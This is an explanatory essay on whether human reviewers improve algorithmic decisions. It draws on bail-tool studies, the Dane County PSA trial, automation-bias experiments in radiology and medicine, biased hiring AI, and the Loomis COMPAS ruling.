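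We can't simply assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same score, because that presumes the judge knew nothing useful beyond the score, which is the question at issue. Making no assumption about them leaves the range of possible answers too wide to be useful. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) tried the most and least favourable assumptions about the city's jailed defendants, and found that the share of judges who did worse than the tool could be anything from 0% to 98%.

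### Sixty-two judges in one city

Angelova and colleagues studied 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain, or 18% overall. Some overrides may only mean that a judge wants fewer people in jail, not that she disagrees about who is risky. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the tool at the judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 85% of her defendants, they estimated what the misconduct rate would have been if she had released the 85% with the lowest risk scores. A judge who differs from the tool only in leniency would match that rate, so a higher rate among the people she released means she is worse than the tool at telling who is risky.

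Some of the people with the lowest scores were jailed by the judge, so the researchers still had to estimate how they would have behaved if released. They used the court's rota, because chance largely determined which judge a defendant got within a given shift, and the judges therefore saw similar mixes of people. When a judge released nearly everyone below a certain score, the researchers could see how that whole group behaved when released, including people whom stricter judges would have jailed. For each cut-off score, they plotted the judges' release rates against the defendants' misconduct rates, drew a line through the points and read off the misconduct rate at a release rate of 100%.

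On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, a 15% increase. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the tool, and the other 10% did better. About 69% of judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random, though this estimate is rough, with a standard error of 14 points. These numbers come from the working paper. In the *Review of Economic Studies* version, Angelova and colleagues report the same 90/10 split and again find that most judges' overrides were no better than random.

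The judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those released committed misconduct. If the judges had released everyone, the estimated rate would have been 14.7%, so the defendants they released were slightly riskier than a randomly chosen group would have been. Releasing everyone would still have raised the number of defendants who committed misconduct from about 13 to about 15 per 100 arraigned, because more people would have been free to commit it.

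### What the better judges did differently

Angelova and colleagues put judges who were at least 90% likely to be worse than the tool in a "low-skill" group and all the others in a "high-skill" group. The two groups overrode the tool about equally often, at similar scores and for defendants with similar records. Under a test like Colorado's, their overrides would be equally good evidence of independence. Experience, sex, race, party and legal training did not predict which group a judge belonged to, but former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group.

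The groups differed in how they used information that the tool ignored. Judges also saw the defendant's address, telephone number and detailed charges, along with any warnings from a pretrial officer. Low-skill judges were more likely than high-skill judges to jail people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact predicted misconduct well. They were also more likely to release people charged with violence against an adult or flagged for an aggravating factor, such as a threat to a witness, even though these facts did predict misconduct. Among the 28 judges who answered a survey, the low-skill group gave more weight to race, while the high-skill group gave more to mental health, substance abuse and what the defendant could afford.

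The low-skill judges also reacted more to shocking cases. Occasionally a judge heard the case of someone arrested for homicide or another grave violent felony while on pretrial release. The case gave the judge almost no information about the next defendants, and a different judge had usually released the person. Yet over the following four shifts, the low-skill judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points, while the high-skill judges' rate barely changed. Across all judges, the rate fell by 10 points for non-white defendants and less than one point for white defendants. Release rates were back to normal by the fourth shift, and the extra detentions did not detectably reduce the misconduct rate.

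### One judge in Wisconsin

Dane County ran a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a tool that dozens of American jurisdictions give to judges. The PSA scores defendants on age and criminal history using the same formula everywhere, and a local chart turns the scores into a recommendation. In Dane County the choice was between cash bail and a *signature bond*, which lets the defendant go without depositing money. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the court provided the PSA report in a random half of hearings.

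*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,891 first arrests from the trial. A single judge held all of these hearings, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), although Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues' article refers in places to "judges". *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025), which reuses the trial's data, also describes the original study as having one judge.

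Randomisation avoids the selective labels problem if the question is whether seeing the tool helped. Researchers can observe when a judge grants a signature bond and the defendant is rearrested, but not when a judge needlessly imposes cash bail on someone who would not have been rearrested on a signature bond. Because cases are assigned at random, both halves of the trial should contain about the same share of such people. Suppose that 60 of every 100 defendants got a signature bond and were not rearrested when judges didn't see the tool, and that only 57 did when judges saw it. The other three must have received cash bail, although nobody can identify them, so the tool caused three more needless cash bail decisions per 100 defendants.

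It is harder to determine how the tool would have done alone, because it never decided a case. Where the judge and the tool agreed, they made the same errors, so those cases don't affect the comparison. Where the tool recommended cash bail and the judge granted a signature bond, the defendant's later record shows which was right. The outcome is uncertain where the tool recommended a signature bond and the judge set cash bail. The tool's result would be best if all of these defendants would have stayed out of trouble, and worst if none would have. The true result lies between these bounds, which the researchers tightened by combining both halves of the trial. The tool was usually harsher than the judge when they disagreed, which left fewer uncertain cases.

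The judge departed from the tool's recommendation in slightly more than 30% of cases. Seeing the recommendation raised the judge's agreement with it by about 5.6 percentage points but did not measurably improve accuracy. Recommendations can influence judges more than this. Albright found in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* that lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases.

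Used alone, the tool would have imposed needless cash bail substantially more often than the judge did, with no clear difference in how many people it released who were then rearrested. If both errors count equally, the bounds are too wide to show which did better overall. The judge did clearly better if imposing needless cash bail counts at least 1.78 times as much as releasing someone who is then rearrested. The tool was not clearly better at any relative weight between 0.01 and 100. James Greiner, one of the researchers, told the Harvard Gazette that the algorithm seemed to have been "set to be too harsh", and the researchers argued that recalibrating it could fix this.

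The article used interim data from about 40% of the trial's cases. Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) reported on the full trial in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. Among defendants with a score of 5 for new crime, the court granted signature bonds to 45% when it had the tool's report and 58% when it did not. But the rearrest rate for defendants was 28% with the tool and 27% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. Missed court dates, days in jail and racial disparities did not measurably change either.

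### Why do the two studies disagree?

The studies disagree partly because they made different comparisons. Angelova and colleagues tested how well the tool ranks defendants, holding the number of releases fixed. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the tool's actual recommendations, which also depend on the risk level at which it switches to cash bail. A tool that ranks defendants well but recommends cash bail at too low a risk level could do well on the first test and badly on the second. The Dane County result therefore doesn't show that the judge was better than the tool at identifying risky defendants.

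But the city's tool would have passed both tests. It recommended release for about 84% of defendants, an estimated 13.8% of whom would have committed misconduct. The judges released about the same share, and 15.9% of those defendants committed misconduct. Unlike Dane County, the city had set its cut-off close to where its judges set theirs.

The same cut-off can be harsher than some judges and more lenient than others. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a sister trial of the PSA, covering 9,855 cases in four Utah counties, in which the judges were much harsher than the tool. In 52.7% of all the cases they decided without seeing the tool's report, the judges set cash bail although the tool recommended release. When they saw the report, this fell to 46.1%.

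Differences between the tools may also have mattered, because overriding a tool does less harm when the tool predicts risk poorly. The city developed its tool on its own defendants and updated it several times, and a modern machine-learning model would have lowered misconduct by only another 0.4 points. In Dane County, defendants with high scores for missing court missed it only modestly more often than those with low scores, so Griffin and colleagues suspected that the PSA classified risk poorly there.

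The Dane County judge may also have been unusually good. If judges there vary as much as those in the city, about one in ten would beat a good tool, and a trial with one judge cannot show whether this judge was one of them. The judge also had more information than the city judges. According to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an earlier paper on the trial, a police officer's sworn account of the arrest was available in every case, and defence lawyers sometimes described the defendant's job, family and time in the area. In the city, judges generally decided from the written report before a video hearing that lasted less than five minutes.

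How error is defined explains less of the gap between the judges and the tool. Angelova and colleagues found the same pattern when they counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only violent arrests. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the tool. Giving more weight to needless detention would not change the result for the city's judges either. If a judge and the tool release the same number of defendants, each additional release that ends in misconduct means that someone who would not have committed misconduct is detained instead. A judge whose releases lead to more misconduct than the tool's therefore also detains more people needlessly, however the two errors are weighted.

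Both studies count restricting a defendant as correct if he would have committed misconduct when released. This is questionable because a defendant may pay cash bail and go home. Imai and colleagues therefore argue that a score should also reflect the effect of bail. Some defendants will be rearrested whether or not they post bail, and for others bail may even make a new arrest more likely. Griffin and colleagues estimate that only about 5% of Dane County's defendants would misbehave on a signature bond but not on cash bail. If that is right, much of the cash bail that counted as correct in the trial prevented no misconduct, and even a perfect prediction of risk could have done little to reduce crime.

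The city study is the better guide to how a typical judge compares with a good tool, because it covers 62 judges instead of one. Earlier research found similar results. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, describes a 2018 bail study by Kleinberg and colleagues that handled the selective labels problem in a similar way. Judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk nearly as often as those with a 48% risk. In simulations, following an algorithm cut either crime (measured mainly as missed court dates) by up to 24.7% or jailing by up to 41.9%. Rambachan later estimated from the same data that at least 20% of judges made systematic errors in predicting misconduct. But the Dane County trial shows that always following the tool can also do harm if a county has set it badly.

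### Sentencing and hiring

Overrides are harder to judge when a decision has several legitimate aims. Stevenson and Doleac studied a tool that Virginia introduced in 2003 to help judges keep low-risk offenders out of prison. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges often departed from its advice, and that its influence declined over time. Judges tended to be more lenient than the tool based on an offender's age, marital status and employment, but they gave Black offenders longer sentences than it advised. In a simulation, always following the tool led to shorter sentences and fewer people in prison, but slightly more reoffending.

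That simulation assumes that imprisoned offenders would have reoffended at the same rate as released offenders with the same score, so it doesn't solve the selective labels problem. It also can't show that the judges were wrong, because a sentencing judge may consider what an offender deserves and whether the sentence will deter others, and the tool predicts neither. An override that looks like a bad prediction may serve an aim that the outcome data don't measure, which researchers call the *omitted payoff problem*. The racial difference is more troubling, since none of those aims would justify it.

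Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied managers who could hire applicants against the results of a job test. According to Angelova and colleagues' summary, managers who frequently overrode the test ended up with worse hires. In the bail study, however, good and bad judges overrode the tool equally often, so watching for frequent overriders would not have identified the bad judges.

### One rule for good and bad reviewers

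Requiring a human final decision gives every reviewer the same power, regardless of skill. In the city, low-skill judges raised misconduct by an average of 3.5 points relative to the tool, while high-skill judges lowered it by 1.5. Overall, misconduct rose by an average of 2.4 points, so the high-skill group must have handled roughly a fifth of the cases. That share is larger than the 10% of judges who beat the tool because the group also includes judges whose results were too uncertain to show whether they beat it.

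These figures allow a rough comparison with using the tool alone. Misconduct is 2.4 points higher if every judge may override the tool and about 0.3 points lower if only the high-skill group may. The 0.3-point reduction is probably overstated, because the researchers used the same cases to pick the group and to measure its performance. On these numbers, nearly all of the gain from limiting overrides to this group would come from preventing bad overrides rather than keeping good ones.

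Public pressure doesn't seem to make judges use an algorithm better. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, studied judges facing competitive partisan elections. Shortly before the vote, these judges were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. They returned to their usual behavior soon afterwards, and misconduct by defendants barely changed.

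Angelova and colleagues conclude that no single policy on human oversight will suit every setting, because the effect of oversight depends on who does it. Judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second. But even with nearly 38,000 cases and close to random assignment, the estimates for most individual judges were too imprecise to show reliably how good each one was. A benefits office with a dozen caseworkers has far less data, so it has to give the same power to override to a caseworker who spots typing errors and to one who distrusts claimants without a telephone.

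## Why do reviewers miss errors and reject good advice?

A reviewer can make decisions worse by confirming a wrong recommendation or by overriding a right one. In some of the best experiments, the same people made both mistakes on the same set of cases. But psychologists have mostly studied the mistakes separately, as *automation bias* and *algorithm aversion*, which gives the impression that some people trust machines too much and others too little.

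### Acting on wrong advice

Automation bias takes two forms. People may act on a machine's wrong advice, or they may overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it.

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested how radiologists respond to wrong advice. In the experiment, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a BI-RADS category, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. The screen showed a suggested category that supposedly came from an AI system, but the researchers had chosen it. The suggestions were correct for the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them, and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

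| Readers | Correct category when the suggestion was right | Correct category when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The drop of up to 60 points combines the harm of wrong advice with the help of right advice, because every reading came with a suggestion. The experiment therefore cannot show how well these radiologists would have read the same images alone. *Augmentation or erosion?* also points out that an error rate of 12 in 40 is far above that of systems in clinical use. In addition, no patient's treatment depended on the answers. Still, when the suggestion was wrong, which is when a screening programme would want a reviewer, even the very experienced readers usually failed to give the correct category. They averaged more than 15 years in the job, according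 to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

The table's middle column shows the opposite mistake, departing from a correct suggestion. All three groups of radiologists did this in roughly a fifth of the cases where the suggestion was right. At these rates, the inexperienced radiologists would have rated about 62% of the 40 test mammograms correctly and the very experienced ones about 71%, compared with 70% for copying every suggestion.

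Training does not reliably prevent reviewers from missing errors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. The physicians had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of them, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

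The physicians given flawed advice averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for those given unaltered advice. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Since only half of the cases contained a planted error, the loss on those cases was probably closer to 28 points. The model was optional, and about 70% of participants used it, according to NEJM Clinician. All the physicians had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether untrained ones would have done worse.

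Bad information can mislead people whatever its source. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave physicians the same wrong advice but attributed it either to an AI or to a human expert. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the advice lowered their accuracy by a similar amount whichever source was named. The experiment used only eight cases and its sample leaned towards less experienced physicians, but it suggests that much of what researchers call automation bias is how people take any advice when they are unsure.

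Following some wrong advice can even be rational, because overriding a usually accurate adviser at random does more harm than good. These points weaken the claim that people are especially gullible about machines, but they don't show that people will catch a machine's errors, which a requirement for a human final decision depends on. An algorithm can also give every caseworker in an office the same wrong advice, while a mistaken colleague misleads only those who ask.

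### Missing what the system did not flag

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) studied missed warnings by tracking the eyes of ten readers from the British breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers judged 60 cases without AI, then again at least six weeks later with a commercial system that marks suspicious areas. The researchers chose the cases so that the system missed a cancer in 14 of them and wrongly marked a healthy breast in another 14.

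The readers' median detection rate for cancers that the system missed fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. With AI, they also fixed their gaze slightly less often on these images, 0.44 times per second instead of 0.47. They seem to have taken the absence of a mark as a sign that there was less to look for.

Among healthy cases that the system had wrongly marked, however, the share that readers correctly cleared rose from 21% without the AI to 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one such case, in which the marks carried suspicion scores of only 10% to 35%. Six of the ten readers marked an area for recall without the AI, and only two did so with it. The low scores may have calmed worries that the readers already had. Readers may also have become less inclined to recall anyone by the second round, which would explain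 both changes. The experiment can't rule this out because everyone read without the AI first.

An AI system can cause this kind of miss and still improve screening overall. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women in which radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 with standard double reading. Cancers found between screening rounds were no more common with AI. Taib and colleagues deliberately included AI errors in nearly half of their test cases, so they measured how readers react to an error rather than how often errors do harm.

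Reviewers often see only the cases the system flags. If the housing benefit algorithm wrongly passes a claim, a caseworker may never open the file. If a screening algorithm gives a low score to a report of child neglect, the person who takes the call may ask fewer questions.

### Failing to learn from results

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether reviewers discover a system's mistakes when they see how their cases turn out, using an invented disease and an invented drug. In the first experiment, 105 physicians each saw 60 fictitious patients. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as having low sensitivity. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and then learned whether the patient recovered. In both groups, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, so the labels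 were meaningless.

The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the patients with the favourable label and 56% of the others. They then rated how well it worked in each group on a scale from 0 to 100. Their ratings averaged 69.5 for the patients with the favourable label and 51 for the others. The correct rating for both groups was 50, the difference between the two recovery rates.

A physician's own choices made the false labels look true. At these rates, she would see about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients recover but only about 14 of the others, because she had withheld an effective drug from more of the second group. To find the mistake, she would have had to compare only the patients who received the drug, who recovered at the same rate in both groups.

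In the second experiment, with 118 physicians, 70% of patients recovered whether or not they took the drug. The physicians gave it to 78% of the patients with the favourable label and 37% of the others. They rated its effectiveness at 68 for the first group and 47 for the second, when the correct rating was zero.

Vinas and colleagues accept that this deference may have been reasonable. The physicians knew nothing else about the disease, nobody told them whether the classification had been tested, and doctors learn to follow established protocols unless they have a strong reason not to. These are fair reasons for how they treated the first few patients, but weaker ones for the ratings, which they gave after seeing 60 outcomes. In the first experiment, the physicians' opinion of the AI's reliability had no detectable effect on how they used the drug, so asking reviewers whether they trust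 a system may be a poor way to measure how far they rely on it.

A fraud score could seem accurate in the same way. If investigators examine only flagged claims, they will find fraud only among those claims, whether or not the flag predicts it.

### Giving good advice too little weight

The term *algorithm aversion* goes back to a 2015 paper by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey. Their participants could base forecasts, such as how well business students would do, on a statistical model or on human judgement. People who had seen the model make mistakes were less willing to rely on it, even if they had also seen it outperform the human forecaster. In the original finding, then, people lost confidence after seeing errors, and they lost it faster in a model than in a person.

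Reviewers can also undervalue an algorithm they think well of. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 radiologists diagnose chest X-rays, with or without an AI's probability estimates and with or without the patient's clinical history. The researchers measured accuracy against the pooled opinion of five experienced chest radiologists, because most of the conditions have no definitive test. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the participants, and only 16% thought it inaccurate. But on average its estimates did not improve participants' accuracy, whereas access to the clinical history, which the AI lacked, improved it.

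The radiologists had not ignored the AI. Their own estimates moved towards its estimates, and their accuracy rose when it was confident and fell when it was uncertain. To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues used a formula for how a person combines two sources of evidence:

log(final odds) = *b* × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + *d* × log(odds from her own information).

The odds are the chance that a disease is present divided by the chance that it is absent. The strength of the evidence is the number by which the AI's output should multiply those odds. An ideal reasoner gives full weight to both the AI's evidence (*b* = 1) and her own information (*d* = 1), and counts only what the AI adds to what she already knows. The radiologists gave the AI less weight than their own information (*b* < *d*), a pattern the researchers call *automation neglect*. They also treated the AI's estimate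 as independent evidence, although it came from the same X-ray they had examined.

Suppose one patient in ten has a disease, so the odds are 1 to 9. A radiologist sees a faint shadow that quadruples the odds to 4 to 9, a 31% chance. The AI also reports 31%, based only on the same shadow, so its report adds no information and she should stay at 31%. Instead she counts the shadow again at half weight (*b* = ½). Halving a logarithm means taking the square root, so she multiplies the odds by 2 and ends at 8 to 9, or 47%, which is too high even though she gave the AI less weight than her own judgement.

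Now suppose the AI has good evidence that the patient is healthy, the reviewer has not noticed this evidence, and the AI's output should divide her odds by 100. At half weight she divides them by 10, so she adjusts in the right direction but not far enough.

The same reviewer can therefore trust an algorithm too much and too little without changing her attitude to it. She overreacts when its output repeats what she already knows and underreacts when it contains something new. Telling her to trust it more would reduce the second error but worsen the first. In Agarwal and colleagues' analysis, AI assistance would still help a radiologist who only underreacted to new information, but double counting what she already knows can make her perform worse than she would without the AI. Offices that automate their clear cases and send the uncertain ones to caseworkers with the score attached could face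 the same problem.

In *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (Krass, 2025), Moehring describes an experiment in which fact-checkers sometimes overrode an AI even when it gave a statement a 95% chance of being true. They mainly overrated their own information, whereas the radiologists underrated the AI's. *Nothing works without the doctor* reports that physicians often went back to their own assessment when they could no longer follow a system's reasons, although a recommendation can be right even if its reasons are unclear.

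### Following advice that suits the reviewer

Reviewers may also accept advice because it matches what they already think. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen reported in 2023 that front-line officials trusted AI recommendations that confirmed their professional judgement. A reviewer who did this would accept an algorithm's errors when they came from a bias she shared.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre examined whether human oversight would stop a discriminatory AI (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). It recruited 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each chose one applicant to hire or lend to from each of 12 pairs. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals' pay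 depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third saw recommendations from a "fair" AI that did not use gender or nationality. The rest saw recommendations from a "generic" AI that used both, and that strongly favoured men and somewhat favoured Germans. The researchers told this last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

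The professionals followed the discriminatory AI as often as the fair one, but they didn't follow either very often. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points higher than the other, they chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by following every recommendation.

Even this weak influence changed who got the job or the loan. Professionals who decided alone tended to favour women. The fair AI removed that preference, while the generic AI led professionals to discriminate against both women and Italian applicants.

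The professionals had stated beforehand which kinds of applicant they preferred. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals overrode the fair AI to suit these preferences and followed the generic AI more often when its recommendations matched them. But the same pattern would appear if the professionals had ignored the AI, because someone who always picks men will usually agree with an AI that favours men. Preferences did not affect choices more when people had an AI to point to, which is a better test of whether they used it as cover for their own biases. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that professionals let a biased AI influence them, but little evidence that they used it this way.

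Recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, appear to have done better. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026), whose first author works for Jobindex, analyses 58,765 vacancies for which the company's recruiters looked for candidates to contact. For each vacancy, an AI recommended 100 CVs, which the recruiter could check or skip before searching the database herself. The paper divides the rate at which women were selected by the rate for men, so 1 means parity.

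| Who selected the candidates | Women's selection rate relative to men's |
|---|---|
| AI alone (top of its list) | 0.70 |
| Recruiters who skipped the AI's list | 0.81 |
| Recruiters who checked the AI's list | 0.85 |
| The same recruiters, choosing from the list | 0.79 |
| The same recruiters, searching afterwards | 0.88 |

Recruiters clearly reduced the imbalance in the AI's list, but seeing the list may not have made them fairer than they would have been without it. They chose when to check it, often based on the vacancy's difficulty and industry, so the difference between 0.81 and 0.85 may come from the vacancies rather than the list. (The paper reports this difference as 0.063, more than its own averages imply.) The measure also compares the selected candidates with everyone whose CV was available, not just those qualified for the vacancy, so a ratio below 1 does not necessarily mean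 that a recruiter treated women unfairly.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. The Danish recruiters, and very probably the professionals in the Commission's experiment, reduced a bias that the AI alone would have applied in full. But the Commission's participants removed only part of it, and treated women worse than people without AI did. They had to pick one of two applicants and could see each applicant's gender and the AI's grades. The Danish recruiters could not see names, photographs or gender. They contacted about 23 people per vacancy and could add candidates the AI had left out, an option reviewers lack if they may only accept or reject a recommendation.

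### Caseload, rare errors and lost skill

Most of these experiments gave reviewers many errors to find and no manager to answer to. The caseworker with forty claims to clear by noon is in a different position. If the algorithm is wrong about 2% of claims, her forty will contain 0.8 errors on average, and on nearly half of mornings they will contain none. Checking each claim for six minutes would take her four hours, most of it spent confirming that the algorithm was right. It would be natural for her to check less carefully each week.

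A better algorithm can make reviewers less careful. Kaya and Bogers cite an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters benefited from a lower-quality AI but performed worse than inexperienced recruiters when they had a higher-quality one. Dell'Acqua called this "falling asleep at the wheel". Time pressure probably matters too. At Jobindex, the share of women rose with each stage of scrutiny, from candidates whose CVs recruiters viewed, to those whose CVs they opened, to those they contacted. The company tells recruiters to spend less time on each vacancy in busy periods, which Kaya and Bogers think may explain why the gender ratios varied from month to month.

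Reviewers may also avoid disagreeing with an algorithm when it is more trouble than agreeing. A caseworker's manager might ask her to explain every override, right or wrong, but never ask her to explain why she agreed. In interviews after the Commission's experiment, the professionals said they saw their role as representing their employer, and they expressed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override and complained that they never learned whether their decisions or the AI's had been correct.

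Frequent false alarms make reviewers more likely to ignore a system. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an outside evaluation of the Epic Sepsis Model, a warning tool used in hundreds of American hospitals. The evaluation found that about 88% of the model's alerts were false and that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. A nurse who stopped responding to such alerts would usually be right but would sometimes overlook a patient in danger. Staff also see alerts one patient at a time, which makes it hard for them to notice how poorly a tool performs overall.

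Reviewers may also lose the skill they need for checking. The same review describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI for colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of examinations in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of those they did without AI in the three months after. Differences in patients or season may explain some of the drop, because the study compared two periods instead of assigning doctors at random. It also can't show whether the drop lasts.

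Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial control rooms, anticipated many of these problems in her 1983 article *Ironies of Automation*. She argued that engineers automate a task because the machine does it better than the operator, then ask the operator to check the machine's work. Operators get less practice at the task, so they become worse at judging how well the machine does it. They also have to stay alert for failures that rarely happen, which people do badly. If the machine uses more information than they can and works faster, they can't check its decision by working it out again and can only judge whether it looks plausible.

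Bainbridge's argument applies to a benefits office that buys a fraud model because it outperformed the caseworkers, then relies on those same caseworkers to find its errors. Her argument is weaker when reviewers can get information the model lacks, as the clinical histories in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment suggest.

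## Does the requirement shield flawed systems from scrutiny?

Bainbridge explained why people are bad at monitoring machines that outperform them. Green builds on this to argue that requiring a reviewer can do harm even if she never changes a decision. In Green's account, officials who don't fully trust a tool require a reviewer to make the final decision and expect her to catch the tool's errors, which she mostly can't do. The agency can then answer critics by pointing to her, so it adopts a tool it should have improved or abandoned. When the tool harms someone, the agency and the vendor blame her.

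Green's claim that people cannot reliably catch errors is right for many settings but not all. High-skill bail judges improved on their city's tool, and Green cites an evaluation in which child-protection staff in Allegheny County overrode many of their tool's errors. In London, by contrast, police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were.

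Experiments on accuracy can't show whether having a human reviewer makes people less suspicious of a tool, or whether the reviewer takes the blame for its mistakes. Even if reviewers never caught an error, the public might still distrust the tool, and a court might hold the agency responsible.

### Risk scores at sentencing

Green's main example of false reassurance is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's decision in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors said Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty only to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included his COMPAS scores, which were high on all three of the tool's risk scales. The report also included a warning that the scores were not intended to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether an offender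 went to prison.

The prosecutor urged the judge to consider the scores anyway. The judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as "high risk to the community". The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history under supervision and the risk assessment. He imposed sentences that began with six years of confinement. Loomis asked to be resentenced, arguing among other things that he could not check the score's accuracy because its developer kept the method secret.

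The Supreme Court refused, holding that judges may consider a COMPAS score but may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or as the determining factor in whether an offender can be safely supervised in the community. Judges must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. The trial judge had said at a hearing after sentencing that he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS, and the Supreme Court concluded that he had given it "little or no weight".

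Green finds this reasoning self-defeating. The court hoped that scores would improve sentences, but a score can't improve a sentence without changing it. If scores may only support sentences that judges would have imposed anyway, there is no reason to use them. The objection applies to the test the court used in Loomis's case, which his sentence passed because the score had made no difference.

The objection is weaker against the rest of the opinion, because the court also approved uses in which a score would affect the sentence, such as diverting low-risk offenders from prison. But that permission is hard to reconcile with the ban on using scores to decide who goes to prison. A judge who considers whether a low score should keep a borderline offender out of prison is also deciding whether to imprison that offender.

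Judges also probably can't tell how much a score influenced them. The trial judge gave his assurance after Loomis had challenged the sentence, and nobody could check it. Green cites experiments in which people who saw a risk score gave more weight to risk without realising it. In Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor*, the law professor Christopher Slobogin similarly predicted that a high score would still make a lenient sentence much less likely. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote separately to stress that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it, and quoted a dictionary to distinguish the words. A judge might find it hard to apply that distinction to her own thinking.

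The best evidence for Green's view is how the court handled its own doubts about the tool. It noted that nobody had completed a study validating COMPAS on Wisconsin's population, that some studies had raised concerns about bias against minority offenders, and that the developer would not disclose how it weighed the factors. The court could have barred the scores from sentencing until the state had tested them, but it let judges keep using them as long as future reports carried a written warning about these problems.

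The court was also reassured by guidance from the state's corrections department, which predicted that staff would disagree with the tool in about 10% of cases. That rate is not evidence that the tool is accurate. The justices had trouble understanding the tool. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote that they repeatedly asked the lawyers how COMPAS worked and got few answers. She thought the court "needed all the help it could get," but it had refused to let the tool's developer file a brief.

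The court in *Loomis* might have upheld the sentence even with less faith in judges' discretion. Loomis's lawyer conceded that he would not have challenged the sentence if the judge had never mentioned the COMPAS score, which made the sentence easy to uphold. The case therefore doesn't prove that faith in judges' discretion saved COMPAS.

### Does a reviewer reassure people?

Agencies behave as if a human reviewer will reassure people. Green describes how Austria's public employment service developed an algorithm to help decide what support each jobseeker should get, and promoted it as objective and precise. When critics objected, the agency called the result merely a "second opinion" that a counsellor would review. A precise tool can still be one opinion among several, but together the two descriptions let an agency credit the algorithm when things go well and blame the counsellor when they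 don't.

Human review helped protect the system from legal challenge, but only for a time. Austria's data protection authority banned the system in August 2020, and an administrative court lifted the ban that December, partly because counsellors made the final decisions. In December 2023 the country's highest administrative court overturned that judgment. Following the same logic as the *SCHUFA* ruling, it held that the algorithm's estimate could itself be an automated decision if it largely determined what counsellors did.

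*Human oversight of AI*, a review article in In-Mind, reports that a growing number of psychological studies find people more comfortable with AI in high-risk settings if a person is involved. People tend to assume that this person will consider individual circumstances, explain the result, listen to objections and answer for mistakes.

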